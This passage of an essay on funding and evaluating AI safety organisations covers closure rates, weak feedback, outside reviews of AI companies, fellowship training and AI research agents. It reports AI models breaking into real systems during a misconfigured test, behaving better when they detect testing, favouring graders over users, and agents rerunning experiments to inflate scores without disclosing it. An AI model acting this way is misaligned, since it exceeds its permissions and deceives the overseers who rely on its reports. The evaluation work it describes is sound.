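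The five endings give critics less support than they might expect. Two groups closed because they couldn't raise enough money, Oxford closed another, and two teams chose to end their own projects. None closed because a funder had studied its work and publicly judged it poor. Lack of money has often taken the place of evaluation in closing organisations, and it will close fewer of them if donations grow several times over.

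### How often nonprofits close

American nonprofits rarely close. *Nonprofit Entry, Exit, and Implications for Sector Growth* (Harrison and Oxley, 2025) found that new ones appear at a rate of 4% to 5% a year, while only 1% to 2% exit. If 1.5% exited each year, 86 out of 100 would still exist after ten years. In Los Angeles County, about 14% of human service nonprofits disbanded between 2002 and 2011, or a little under 2% a year.

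Few nonprofits close, partly because they don't have to satisfy investors. Owners will often close a business if they could earn more elsewhere, but nobody can take a nonprofit's surplus and invest it for personal gain. Harrison and Laincz make this argument in *Entry and Exit in the Nonprofit Sector*. A writer at Econlib, an economics website, thought the sector would be more effective if more nonprofits closed, because closures would mean that donors were paying attention. That is true only if donors can tell which nonprofits to stop supporting.

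*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 70 technical AI safety organisations and gives closure dates for three, all in 2024. By mid-2025 these organisations had existed for a combined total of roughly 280 years, so three closures amount to a rate of about 1% a year, similar to the rate for American nonprofits in general. With only three cases, the true rate could easily be between 0.2% and 3%. One of the three is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which stopped prioritising research but did not close.

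The list also probably misses many closures. Its compiler searched for organisations in 2025, when those that had already closed would have been harder to find. Arkose, AI Safety Support and the Center for AI Policy don't appear in its technical or non-technical table. The field is young, so most of its organisations have had little time to fail. A better count might start from *Map of AI Safety v2*, whose makers keep a "graveyard" of discontinued projects, though someone would have to find out when each one started and ended.

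Even an accurate closure rate would not show how many organisations should have closed. A rate of 1% would be fine if nearly all of them were doing good work, but far too low if a third were not.

### The danger of closing too readily

Funders could respond to all this by giving shorter grants and ending them more often, but with poor information they would close many good groups. Suppose 20 out of 100 organisations are weak, and a funder judges each one correctly 80% of the time. She will identify 16 of the weak ones, but she will also misjudge 16 of the 80 good ones as weak. If she stops funding all 32, half the groups she closes will be good.

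If she instead gave those 32 another year and then reviewed them again, with the same accuracy and fresh evidence, she would close about 13 weak groups and 3 good ones. She would also have funded the weak groups for another year. The second review would help much less if the same person looked at the same evidence, because she would tend to repeat her mistakes.

Rebuilding a good team is usually harder than closing a weak one. The Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford centre where philosophers and scientists studied humanity's long-term prospects, lasted 19 years. The Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring or raising money in 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts, and closed it on 16 April 2024. Because the institute wasn't allowed to ask donors for money, its problem was not that it had outlasted their interest.

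Merton's original form of goal displacement may have contributed. Staff at the Future of Humanity Institute documented how much administrative work it took to get one small grant into their account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The university's side is missing, however, and Sandberg (2024), who had worked at the institute, warned in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that his account would not be unbiased.

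Companies can end a team more quickly and with less harm to its members. In early 2026 OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team, less than 18 months after creating it, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. All seven employees moved to other teams, so nobody had to keep a failing team going to protect their salary. But the team's work was to promote OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting all of humanity, and a company may drop such work because its priorities have changed, even if the team was doing it well.

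Fear of closure can also cause goal displacement. A group with six months of money left has good reason to choose work that will impress a funder within six months. The former staff member at the Center for AI Policy complained that grant reviews favoured groups with immediate, concrete results over those doing slower work. When Lightcone closed its offices, one of its staff raised a related worry about the whole field, writing in *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that a substantial fraction of alignment researchers were mainly trying to "make AI Alignment seem legit". A commenter disagreed, saying that most of them were trying to make progress.

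When Arkose had little money left and almost no feedback, it decided to close rather than try to become something funders might like better.

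## Weak feedback and accountability in alignment research

Arkose could at least ask the people it had called whether the call had helped. An alignment researcher often has nobody to ask whether her work will help to control a very powerful AI system, because that system may not exist for years. Most jobs have a feedback loop, in which people see whether their work succeeded and adjust what they do next. This loop is often slow and sometimes incomplete in alignment research, so a field that grows early could put many people on the wrong track before anyone noticed.

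### Why success is hard to see

Alignment researchers worry most about AI systems capable enough to deceive their operators and resist correction. Until such systems exist, researchers have to test their methods on weaker ones and hope that the results carry over. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) called most current language models "pretty well aligned" but was still very worried about future ones. Anyone who holds both views can't treat good behaviour in current models as proof that a method will work on future ones.

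Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) faces the same difficulty. It argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that the company's models are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning goals or tendencies that conflict with what their developers intended. One limitation is that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, which would make earlier models a poor guide.

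Success in this field also means that something did not happen. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year, and a research programme would halve it to 1% if it works. The chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe would then rise from about 90% to 95%. Someone who initially gave the programme a 50% chance of working should raise that to only about 51% after five years without a catastrophe. Funders could therefore support a very valuable programme and have almost no evidence that it worked.

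Smaller failures happen more often and give more information, but outside testers can miss their causes. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that the usual outside tests, run only on the finished model, could not have caught the problem behind July's Hugging Face breach, because it arose much earlier in development.

### Missing, slow and uncollected feedback

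Alignment researchers sometimes cannot get feedback on their work. For example, nobody can yet test whether a method will control a system far more capable than any built so far. An organisation is not at fault for lacking a result that nobody could have obtained, although a funder may reasonably prefer to pay for work they can check sooner.

More often, feedback exists but is slow or noisy. A fellowship has to wait several years to find out whether its graduates do good research, and it will never know for certain what they would have done without it. Some delays are avoidable, like the one before DeepMind's researchers compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes.

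AI developers can also overlook evidence they already have. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how this happened at Anthropic. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. The search missed one set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Those transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January, that had gone unnoticed in the company's files for about seven months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

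Weak feedback is plainly an organisation's fault only when the organisation doesn't collect feedback that is available, and even then the expense matters. A charity with five staff can't follow every trainee for ten years, but it can write to its trainees once a year and keep a list of the applicants it narrowly rejected as a comparison group.

Early funding can pay for better records and more careful reviews, which would capture feedback that now goes uncollected and reduce some of the noise, but it can't buy test results from systems that nobody has built. If the field's feedback is weak mainly because those systems don't exist yet, a larger field will be nearly as uncertain about its direction as a small one.

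### The accusation

Critics of safety organisations make an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The results of alignment research are hard to measure.
2. Organisations therefore report what they can count, such as papers, citations and graduates placed in jobs.
3. These numbers can rise without AI becoming any safer.
4. An organisation can therefore use "impact is hard to measure" to excuse any record, including a bad one.

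If this is right, goal displacement could go unnoticed for years, and building capacity early would increase the number of organisations where it could happen. Each step of the argument is partly true, but the later steps are weaker.

### How far experts agree

Weak results would matter less if experts could recognise good research in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides some of the best evidence on this, although it mainly tests how well AI models judge safety research, using human judgements for comparison. An AI model wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four researchers, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

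Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, agreement with researchers from the other pair was still close to half overall. It reached 68% when the person judging felt strongly confident, but those cases made up less than a fifth of the comparisons.

The finished test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and Baig and colleagues estimated that human researchers agree with its labels 77% of the time. This is not the rate at which experts agree about safety research in general, because the test includes only the easier pairs, in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Grantmakers also have to decide about the harder pairs.

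Low agreement still leaves room for some skill. Suppose that one of two proposals really is better, and that each judge independently picks it with probability a. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

Two experts who judge independently and are each right about 62% of the time would agree on 53% of comparisons. If each were right 80% of the time, they would agree on 68%. Experts who seem to disagree almost at random could therefore each be right more often than not, and a funder who followed the majority of five experts with 62% accuracy would be right about 72% of the time. With so few comparisons, though, the researchers' 53% agreement could also be due to chance.

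The formula also assumes that the judges' errors are independent. All ten researchers came from MATS or from Constellation, a research centre where many safety groups work. People who trained together may share wrong ideas, in which case they would agree more often than their accuracy alone would explain. Adding a sixth judge with the same background would then provide very little new information.

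Judging by recordings of the discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, 9% because somebody did not know about earlier work, and 11% because the text was confusing or the instructions were unclear. More careful reading would probably remove many of these, since the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal, including the discussion. But a funder who allowed more time still couldn't settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how well a technique would work or how future AI would behave, or the 21% that came from different views about what makes a proposal valuable.

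AI models can't yet take over this kind of judgement. The best one, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. The margin of error for each was about ten percentage points.

Feedback in alignment research is mostly weak on the choice of what to work on, but better on finished research with a specific aim. For example, DeepMind's team could measure whether autoencoders detected harmful requests, and AI agents can already do some of the research on failures that a computer can score. When feedback is weak, researchers may drift towards whatever they can score and neglect problems that matter more.

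### What organisations count

Safety organisations often report their outputs and the attention these receive. In a summary of its first year, Apollo Research (2024) described a demonstration, made for the UK's AI Safety Summit, that language models can deceive their users under pressure. It noted that experts, the BBC and Bloomberg had referred to the accompanying paper, and that a workshop had accepted the paper for a talk. It also listed three papers on interpretability.

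The demonstration was meant to help policymakers and the public understand a risk. Getting their attention was part of that aim, so the press coverage is some evidence that it worked. The three interpretability papers are harder to assess without knowing whether anyone used them.

In June 2026, METR (2026) sent its donors a progress report that emphasised a different kind of achievement. METR said that deeper access to companies had allowed it to put a limit on the risk from their models "without the caveats needed by previous projects". This is closer to a result, because a government or a company's board could use it to make a decision, though a donor would still want to know whether any had done so.

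Training programmes wait longer for feedback. MATS places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. For its summer 2026 cohort, it offered many applicants a test of research taste, in which they evaluated a made-up research direction. About 394 of roughly 600 late-stage applicants for empirical research took it. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* examined whether their scores predicted which of them the programme later ranked.

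That is a sensible question for a programme with far more applicants than places. But the test and the ranking both come before the fellows have done any research at MATS, so even a perfect match would show only that the test reproduced the selectors' judgement. If MATS keeps the scores, it can compare them in 2029 with what all the applicants, including those it rejected, have done since. The comparison would be noisy, but it would use evidence the programme already has.

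Counting outputs is a reasonable first check. A group that publishes nothing and trains nobody is probably achieving little, unless it has a good reason to work in private. Publication also lets other people find mistakes, and most of what the field knows about the weaknesses of sparse autoencoders comes from published work. But a funder that only counts outputs gives groups an incentive to produce more papers.

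### Scores that rise without safety work

A safety score seems more useful than a count of papers because it describes how a model behaves. In the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether such scores measure anything separate from general ability. For each of dozens of language models, they combined results on ordinary tests, such as reasoning and knowledge, into a single capability score. They then calculated how closely the models' results on safety tests followed that score.

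Scores on many safety tests correlated closely with models' general capabilities, including scores on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could improve its result on a test like this by training a larger model, then describe the improvement as progress in safety. On tests of dangerous knowledge, however, more capable models did worse because they knew more of it.

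If larger models repeat fewer falsehoods, their users are better off, even when the improvement closely tracks general progress. But a safety organisation can't take credit for a gain that would have come anyway. Ren and colleagues wanted the field to focus on safety goals that researchers can separate from general progress.

Some later measurements do separate safety from general ability. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described joint work with OpenAI on models that learn by trial and reward. As this training went on, the models could increasingly favour what a grader would prefer over what users had asked for, so longer training alone could not improve that measure. TASTE also seems partly separate from general ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which were among the best models at ordinary tasks, scored near chance on it. But TASTE measures judgement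 about research, and a model with excellent judgement might still be unsafe.

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested, a newer problem that may be worse than the one Ren and colleagues found. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that this awareness affects how models behave, and Anthropic's risk report lists as a limitation that it may be more common than the company believes. A model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would get a better safety score without being safer. Comparing its score with its general ability would not reveal this, because the score would be wrong.

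### When "hard to measure" becomes an excuse

Suppose a good research group has a 20% chance of an important result each year, and a poor group has a 5% chance. After three years, 51% of good groups and 86% of poor ones will have had no important result. A funder who began with even odds that a group was good should lower her estimate to 37% after three years without one. The group can truthfully reply that this is weak evidence. After ten years without an important result, her estimate should fall to 15%, but she will have funded the group for the whole decade.

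If the funder accepts the excuse, it can protect a poorly performing group for a long time. Arkose did not receive such patience, but the accusation will become more serious if donations grow faster than the number of people able to examine them.

The difficulty of predicting how future AI will behave also doesn't excuse many of the failings in alignment research. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a survey about how people were using the model. METR criticised the survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions, and found that Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no".

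METR nonetheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, because better evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Similarly, a funder may not know whether a research group's work will matter in ten years, but she can check whether the group's arguments support its claims.

### What an organisation can offer instead

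A research group can write down what it expects before it runs an experiment. If it makes twenty predictions, each with 80% confidence, about sixteen should come true. If only nine do, the group understands its subject less well than it thinks. A funder can learn this within a year, even if none of the experiments has yet made any AI system safer. A group could cheat by predicting only obvious things, so it helps if outsiders choose some of the questions or make their own forecasts for comparison.

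Planted flaws give faster feedback on methods. One team deliberately gives a model a fault, such as a hidden goal, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is. Suppose a good method finds such a flaw 70% of the time and a poor one 30%. If a method succeeds three times out of three, the odds that it is good improve by a factor of

(0.7 / 0.3)³ ≈ 13

By comparison, the ten years without a breakthrough in the earlier example shifted the odds by less than a factor of 6. A few months of well-designed tests can therefore be more informative than a decade of waiting. However, the tests are limited because people plant flaws they can already imagine. A flaw that arises naturally in training may be harder to find, and a capable model might hide one better than any model does today.

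A group can also state in advance what would make it stop. For example, a team working on sparse autoencoders in 2023 could have promised to give up on using them to detect harmful requests if they had not outperformed linear probes by a certain date. That promise would have made it harder for the team to continue out of habit.

Such promises depend on who decides whether the condition has been met. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Anthropic's August report included an updated threshold for automated AI research. The update may have been justified, since a threshold can turn out to be badly written, but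 a research group that can both judge and rewrite its own stopping conditions will seldom have to stop.

### Outside review

METR's reviews of Anthropic are the most developed example of outsiders checking a safety argument. Anthropic began with a trial run in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of the company's models contributing to a catastrophe by acting on their own was very low but "not fully negligible". Anthropic published the report with an internal review and a review by METR.

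A year later, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that the catastrophic risk from misalignment was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, they said their best guess was that the claim was correct. However, they called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

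They agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. A model too weak to cause a catastrophe is safe for now whether or not alignment research has worked, so its safety doesn't show that the research works. The reassurance also lasts only until the company trains a stronger model.

Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication, although it removed nothing. METR had much better access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers.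 METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, so considerable uncertainty remained even with better access.

### Assessors inside the companies

In the autumn of 2026 companies began to let some reviewers work inside them. Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's in October. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compared their tasks and terms, and two of the four published further details:

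| Assessor at OpenAI | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
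| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out unusually clear terms for a six-week project starting in early December. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI provides computing power and workspace. OpenAI approves the staff who take part, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will also give the full findings, including those about internal models, to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

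Mowshowitz welcomed the arrangements but argued that they fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. This limits what Transluce can rule out, because a company that chooses which records to share could accidentally leave out an important one, as Anthropic did when it first searched its transcripts.

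Gyges (2026) argued more broadly, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Its staff also have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works out of Constellation, which hosts some company employees too. METR had disclosed these ties itself. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

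The objection about authority is correct, because METR can publish a criticism but can't make a company act on it. The objection about independence is harder to settle. In each of its three reviews of Anthropic's 2026 reports, METR agreed that the risk was low, which is what one would expect if the risk really was low or if the reviewers were too friendly. But METR also publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and said so when the company had removed something important. A reviewer who mainly wanted to please Anthropic could easily have avoided both.

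These assessors check AI companies, whereas early builders mostly fund nonprofits. A large nonprofit could accept similar scrutiny. Apollo's project at OpenAI involves six people for four months, or two person-years. For Resolution, which expects to have 40 to 80 staff, a review of that size would equal 2.5% to 5% of its staff's work in a year. The reviewers could check whether Resolution's predictions had come true and whether it had dropped the projects it promised to drop. They should probably come from outside the small group of organisations that trained its researchers.

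## Training that goes out of date before it is used

A funder who wants more experienced alignment researchers in 2028 has to start training some of them now and guess what they will need to know by then. AI systems can already do part of what many trainees are learning.

### From a first course to a first job

Many people enter AI safety through a short part-time course, such as the ones BlueDot Impact runs. Some then spend a few months in a fellowship, where an experienced researcher supervises their project, and look for a job when it ends. Others do a doctorate first, which usually takes about five years in the United States.

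MATS, a mentoring programme, runs one of the best-known AI safety fellowships. About 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 cohort, according to MATS (2026), and roughly one in eighteen got a place. Fellows spend 12 weeks with a mentor and a research manager, who helps when a project stalls. MATS says that fellows in past cohorts first wrote a research plan or proposal and later presented a poster at a symposium.

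MATS says it gives each fellow a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing power, and housing, food and travel. Stipends and computing alone therefore cost about $5.2 million for a cohort of 120. MATS also announced that technical fellows in the winter 2027 cohort can use up to $16,000 of computing a month, so a fellow who uses the full amount could cost more than $67,000 before housing.

MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. That is a good result, but MATS rejects seventeen of every eighteen applicants, so it probably picks many people who would have found such work anyway. Other evidence on its alumni is more limited. A 2025 survey had 123 respondents, and MATS warns that they were mostly engaged or successful alumni, whose views on how much the programme helped them are only opinions. In MATS's 2024 alumni report, 54% of respondents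 had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. The report also listed Anthropic's pretraining team, which works on making models more capable, among the places alumni had gone.

Someone who applied for the winter cohort in September 2026 will finish on 10 April 2027, around when many of Anthropic's staff can first give away large amounts. A student who began a doctorate the same month will finish in about 2031. New researchers on either route may do useful work quickly, but most will probably need someone else to choose and check their projects for at least another year.

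### General and specific skills

General skills remain useful when the tools change. Someone who can manage a team, design a fair test or judge whether an experiment supports its conclusion can do so on almost any research agenda. A specific skill depends on a particular tool or method, such as training sparse autoencoders for one family of models.

Suppose the value of a specific skill halves every 18 months. After t months, the share left is

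2^(−t/18)

If people learn a skill 24 months before there is money to employ them, about 40% of its value is left when the money arrives. If they learn it six months before, 79% is left. For a doctoral student who learns it four years before graduating, 16% is left at graduation.

Most training teaches both kinds of skill at once. A fellow who spends 12 weeks on one method also gets practice in planning experiments and explaining results. If a share g of the value of her training is general and doesn't fade, the share left after 24 months is

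g + 0.4(1 − g)

If half the value of her training is general (g = 0.5), she keeps 70% of it. In the earlier model of early and late building, early building was the better choice only if capacity that was fairly easy to redirect kept at least about 74% of its value. Training meets that standard only if at least roughly 56% of its value is general.

This calculation is too pessimistic about people who find work straight away, since they will keep learning. It fits best when a funder trains people for jobs that don't exist yet and the trainees spend the two years doing something else. The 18-month half-life is an assumption, and it implies that training loses value much faster than it has in most technical careers.

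### How quickly technical skills have aged

In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) compared American job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 advertisements in 2019 and had been absent or at least twenty times rarer in 2007. In 2019, 47% of advertisements for computing and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20% for jobs in education or law. About 16% of the computing and mathematical advertisements from 2007 listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019, such as Adobe Flash.

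Graduates in computer science and engineering earned about 45% more than other graduates early in their careers, but only 33% more by age 50. The decline came from the jobs rather than the degrees. People with other degrees who worked in computing and engineering started out earning almost 40% more, but this advantage fell to 20% within a decade. For computer science and engineering graduates who worked in other occupations, the advantage grew.

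Deming and Noray explained the pattern with a simple model. A worker's productivity in year t of her career is proportional to

[H + (t − 1)a](1 − Δ)ᵗ⁻¹

where H is what she learned in training, a is what she learns each year at work, and Δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year. Suppose H is 10 and a is 2. If the job never changed, her productivity would rise from 10 in the first year to 14 in the third. If 5% of tasks were new each year, it would reach 12.6. An 18-month half-life means that about 37% of tasks are new each year, and her productivity would then fall to 5.6 despite everything she had learned. She would only just keep up if about 15% were new.

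An earnings advantage that halves in a decade fades nearly seven times more slowly than the invented skill. The two aren't directly comparable, because a salary also reflects what people have learned since they were hired. Demand for skill with a single tool can fall much faster than the wages of the people who use it. According to a study by Horton and Tambe that Deming and Noray cite, demand for Flash skills collapsed after Apple said it would stop supporting Flash, but programmers' wages did not, because the programmers quickly learned other things.

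That is encouraging for anyone training in AI safety who has a job and time to learn. But programmes should still teach some current tools, because employers often want people who can use them. Other research that Deming and Noray cite found that countries with more vocational training had lower unemployment among young people entering work, but higher unemployment later in life. A fellowship that teaches one current method well may similarly get its fellows hired in 2027 but leave them with more to relearn in 2029.

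### From shortage to glut

Training can also produce too many workers, even if their skills stay useful. The economist Richard Freeman studied this problem in *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers* (1976). "Cobweb" refers to the pattern that wages and employment trace on a graph as they overshoot and then correct.

The National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018) describes what happens when demand for engineers rises suddenly, as it did when NASA was founded in 1958. Employers want more engineers, but universities need about four years to train them, so wages jump and employers complain of a shortage. The high wages attract students. When those students graduate together, wages fall and people start talking about a glut. Fewer students then enrol, which leads to another shortage.

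Suppose 80,000 engineers earn $100,000 each, and demand then rises enough that the market would eventually settle at 100,000 engineers earning $125,000. Training takes four years, so wages first jump to $145,000. If each extra $1,000 of salary attracts another 800 people, there will be 116,000 engineers four years later, and employers will hire them all only at $109,000. The students who enrolled when engineers earned $145,000 will have trained for a salary that is no longer available. The number of engineers then drops to about 87,000 and rises again to 110,000, with each swing smaller than the last.

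In the model, students look only at today's wages. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that a model in which students partly anticipate future demand also fits the American data reasonably well. Such students would cause smaller swings. Immigration helps too, because employers can bring in engineers from abroad within about a year. But a National Academies workshop report noted that adjustment can be slow if students don't know which fields are opening up or need a lot of retraining to change fields.

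The first complaints of a shortage may also be wrong. Kuehn and Salzman (2018), in a chapter also called *The Engineering Labor Market*, described decades of warnings that America had too few engineers, which peaked after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. Economists who looked at wages and employment found little evidence of a shortage. Between 1993 and 2013, at most about half of workers with engineering degrees said they were working as engineers. Many of the others may have preferred better jobs elsewhere, so this doesn't mean half the training was wasted.

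Biomedical research offers a closer parallel to AI safety, since its funders pay for training as well as jobs. The budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) grew from about $13.7 billion in 1998 to almost $28.1 billion in 2004. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* (Blume-Kohout and Clack, 2013) found that a 1% rise in biomedical scientists' relative wages was associated with about 3.4% more new doctoral students. Enrolment followed student funding even more closely, as each additional NIH-funded student position brought in about one more student that same year. Many of these students graduated just as the budget stopped growing, and faced lower starting pay and longer spells in temporary research posts.

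Donors to AI safety could cause the same problem by paying for training places before there are jobs. A single fellowship attracted 2,200 applicants, so new places will fill whatever the job prospects. Safety organisations have roughly 1,100 full-time jobs. If that number grew by 40% in a year, there would be about 440 new jobs, while fellowships were on course to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, or about five for each new job. The real competition is less severe, because some graduates go to AI companies, return to university or complete more than one fellowship.

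A 12-week fellowship can correct its intake much faster than a five-year doctorate. If few of the spring's graduates find work, the organisers can offer fewer places in the autumn. But they will only do so if they track what happened to every fellow, and if their funders don't judge them by how many people they train.

### Work that AI agents already do well

New technical researchers often start by testing which of several methods best reduces a known problem. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave this kind of work to AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8. They chose ten failures with existing benchmarks, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with jailbreaks, and looked for ways to reduce each one in small open models.

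For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on one graphics processor, and posted the result for the others to build on. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on three to five benchmarks for that failure, so an agent gained nothing by improving only one. A separate check rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematical ability, general knowledge or instruction-following.

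For all ten failures, the best-scoring methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, it had raised that model's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas for seven of the failures from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop a proposal. The agents beat the best human idea for all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

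The contest favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. But the result is important even if the researchers would have won with more time, because an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the graphics processor, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. A MATS fellow who works 40 hours a week earns about $40 an hour from the stipend alone and has less experience than most of the people the agents beat.

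This is strong evidence that one skill, finding a training method that improves a known score, is already losing its value to employers. It is much weaker evidence about alignment research that has no reliable score.

### Work that AI agents still do badly

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested a harder kind of research. For each of two unpublished papers, they gave an agent the central question, six days, computing power for experiments, and $3,000 of access to AI models. The papers' authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a major conference.

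The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the graders scored both papers as clear rejections, with 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents understood the questions and proposed directions similar to the human authors'. They dropped these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and presented weak negative results as real findings.

The agents also managed their projects poorly. They left more than half of their budget for AI models unspent and gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the research, the agents added caveats to the paper and kept the same unpromising approach. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

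Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. But the main agents in this test used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did so well for Chen and colleagues. The difference in results therefore probably comes from the kind of work, because an agent doing open-ended research has to notice for itself when an approach has failed, which a benchmark would show it.

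However, a clear score is not always enough. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) reported a test by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies AI progress, in which models had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper they hadn't seen. After an adjustment for slower training, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain. Claude Fable 5 made no real improvement. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper still failed to match the human technique.

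Both models inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Neither explained this properly in its write-up, so people had to check every result. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts by their agents, and most of it was the same practice of rerunning an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance.

Later evidence is mixed. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes an agent that, in October, chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers judged the papers good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. The study concluded that such agents most need to improve at choosing questions that matter.

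In the same month, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on Epoch's regular work, including planning research projects. The best two scored 65% on average. In a smaller test earlier in the year, AI had failed every task that a senior Epoch researcher tried to give it. The two tests used different tasks, so comparing the results doesn't give a rate of progress, but the researcher had forecast only that AI would pass some of the earlier tasks by the end of the decade.

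AI companies already seem to be gaining a lot from AI. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration (Lorica 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities were becoming harder to measure.

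### Which people become scarcer

This evidence could mean that donors should train fewer junior technical researchers, because AI will do their work before the money to hire them arrives. It could also mean that cheap automated research will create a shortage of people who can direct and check it.

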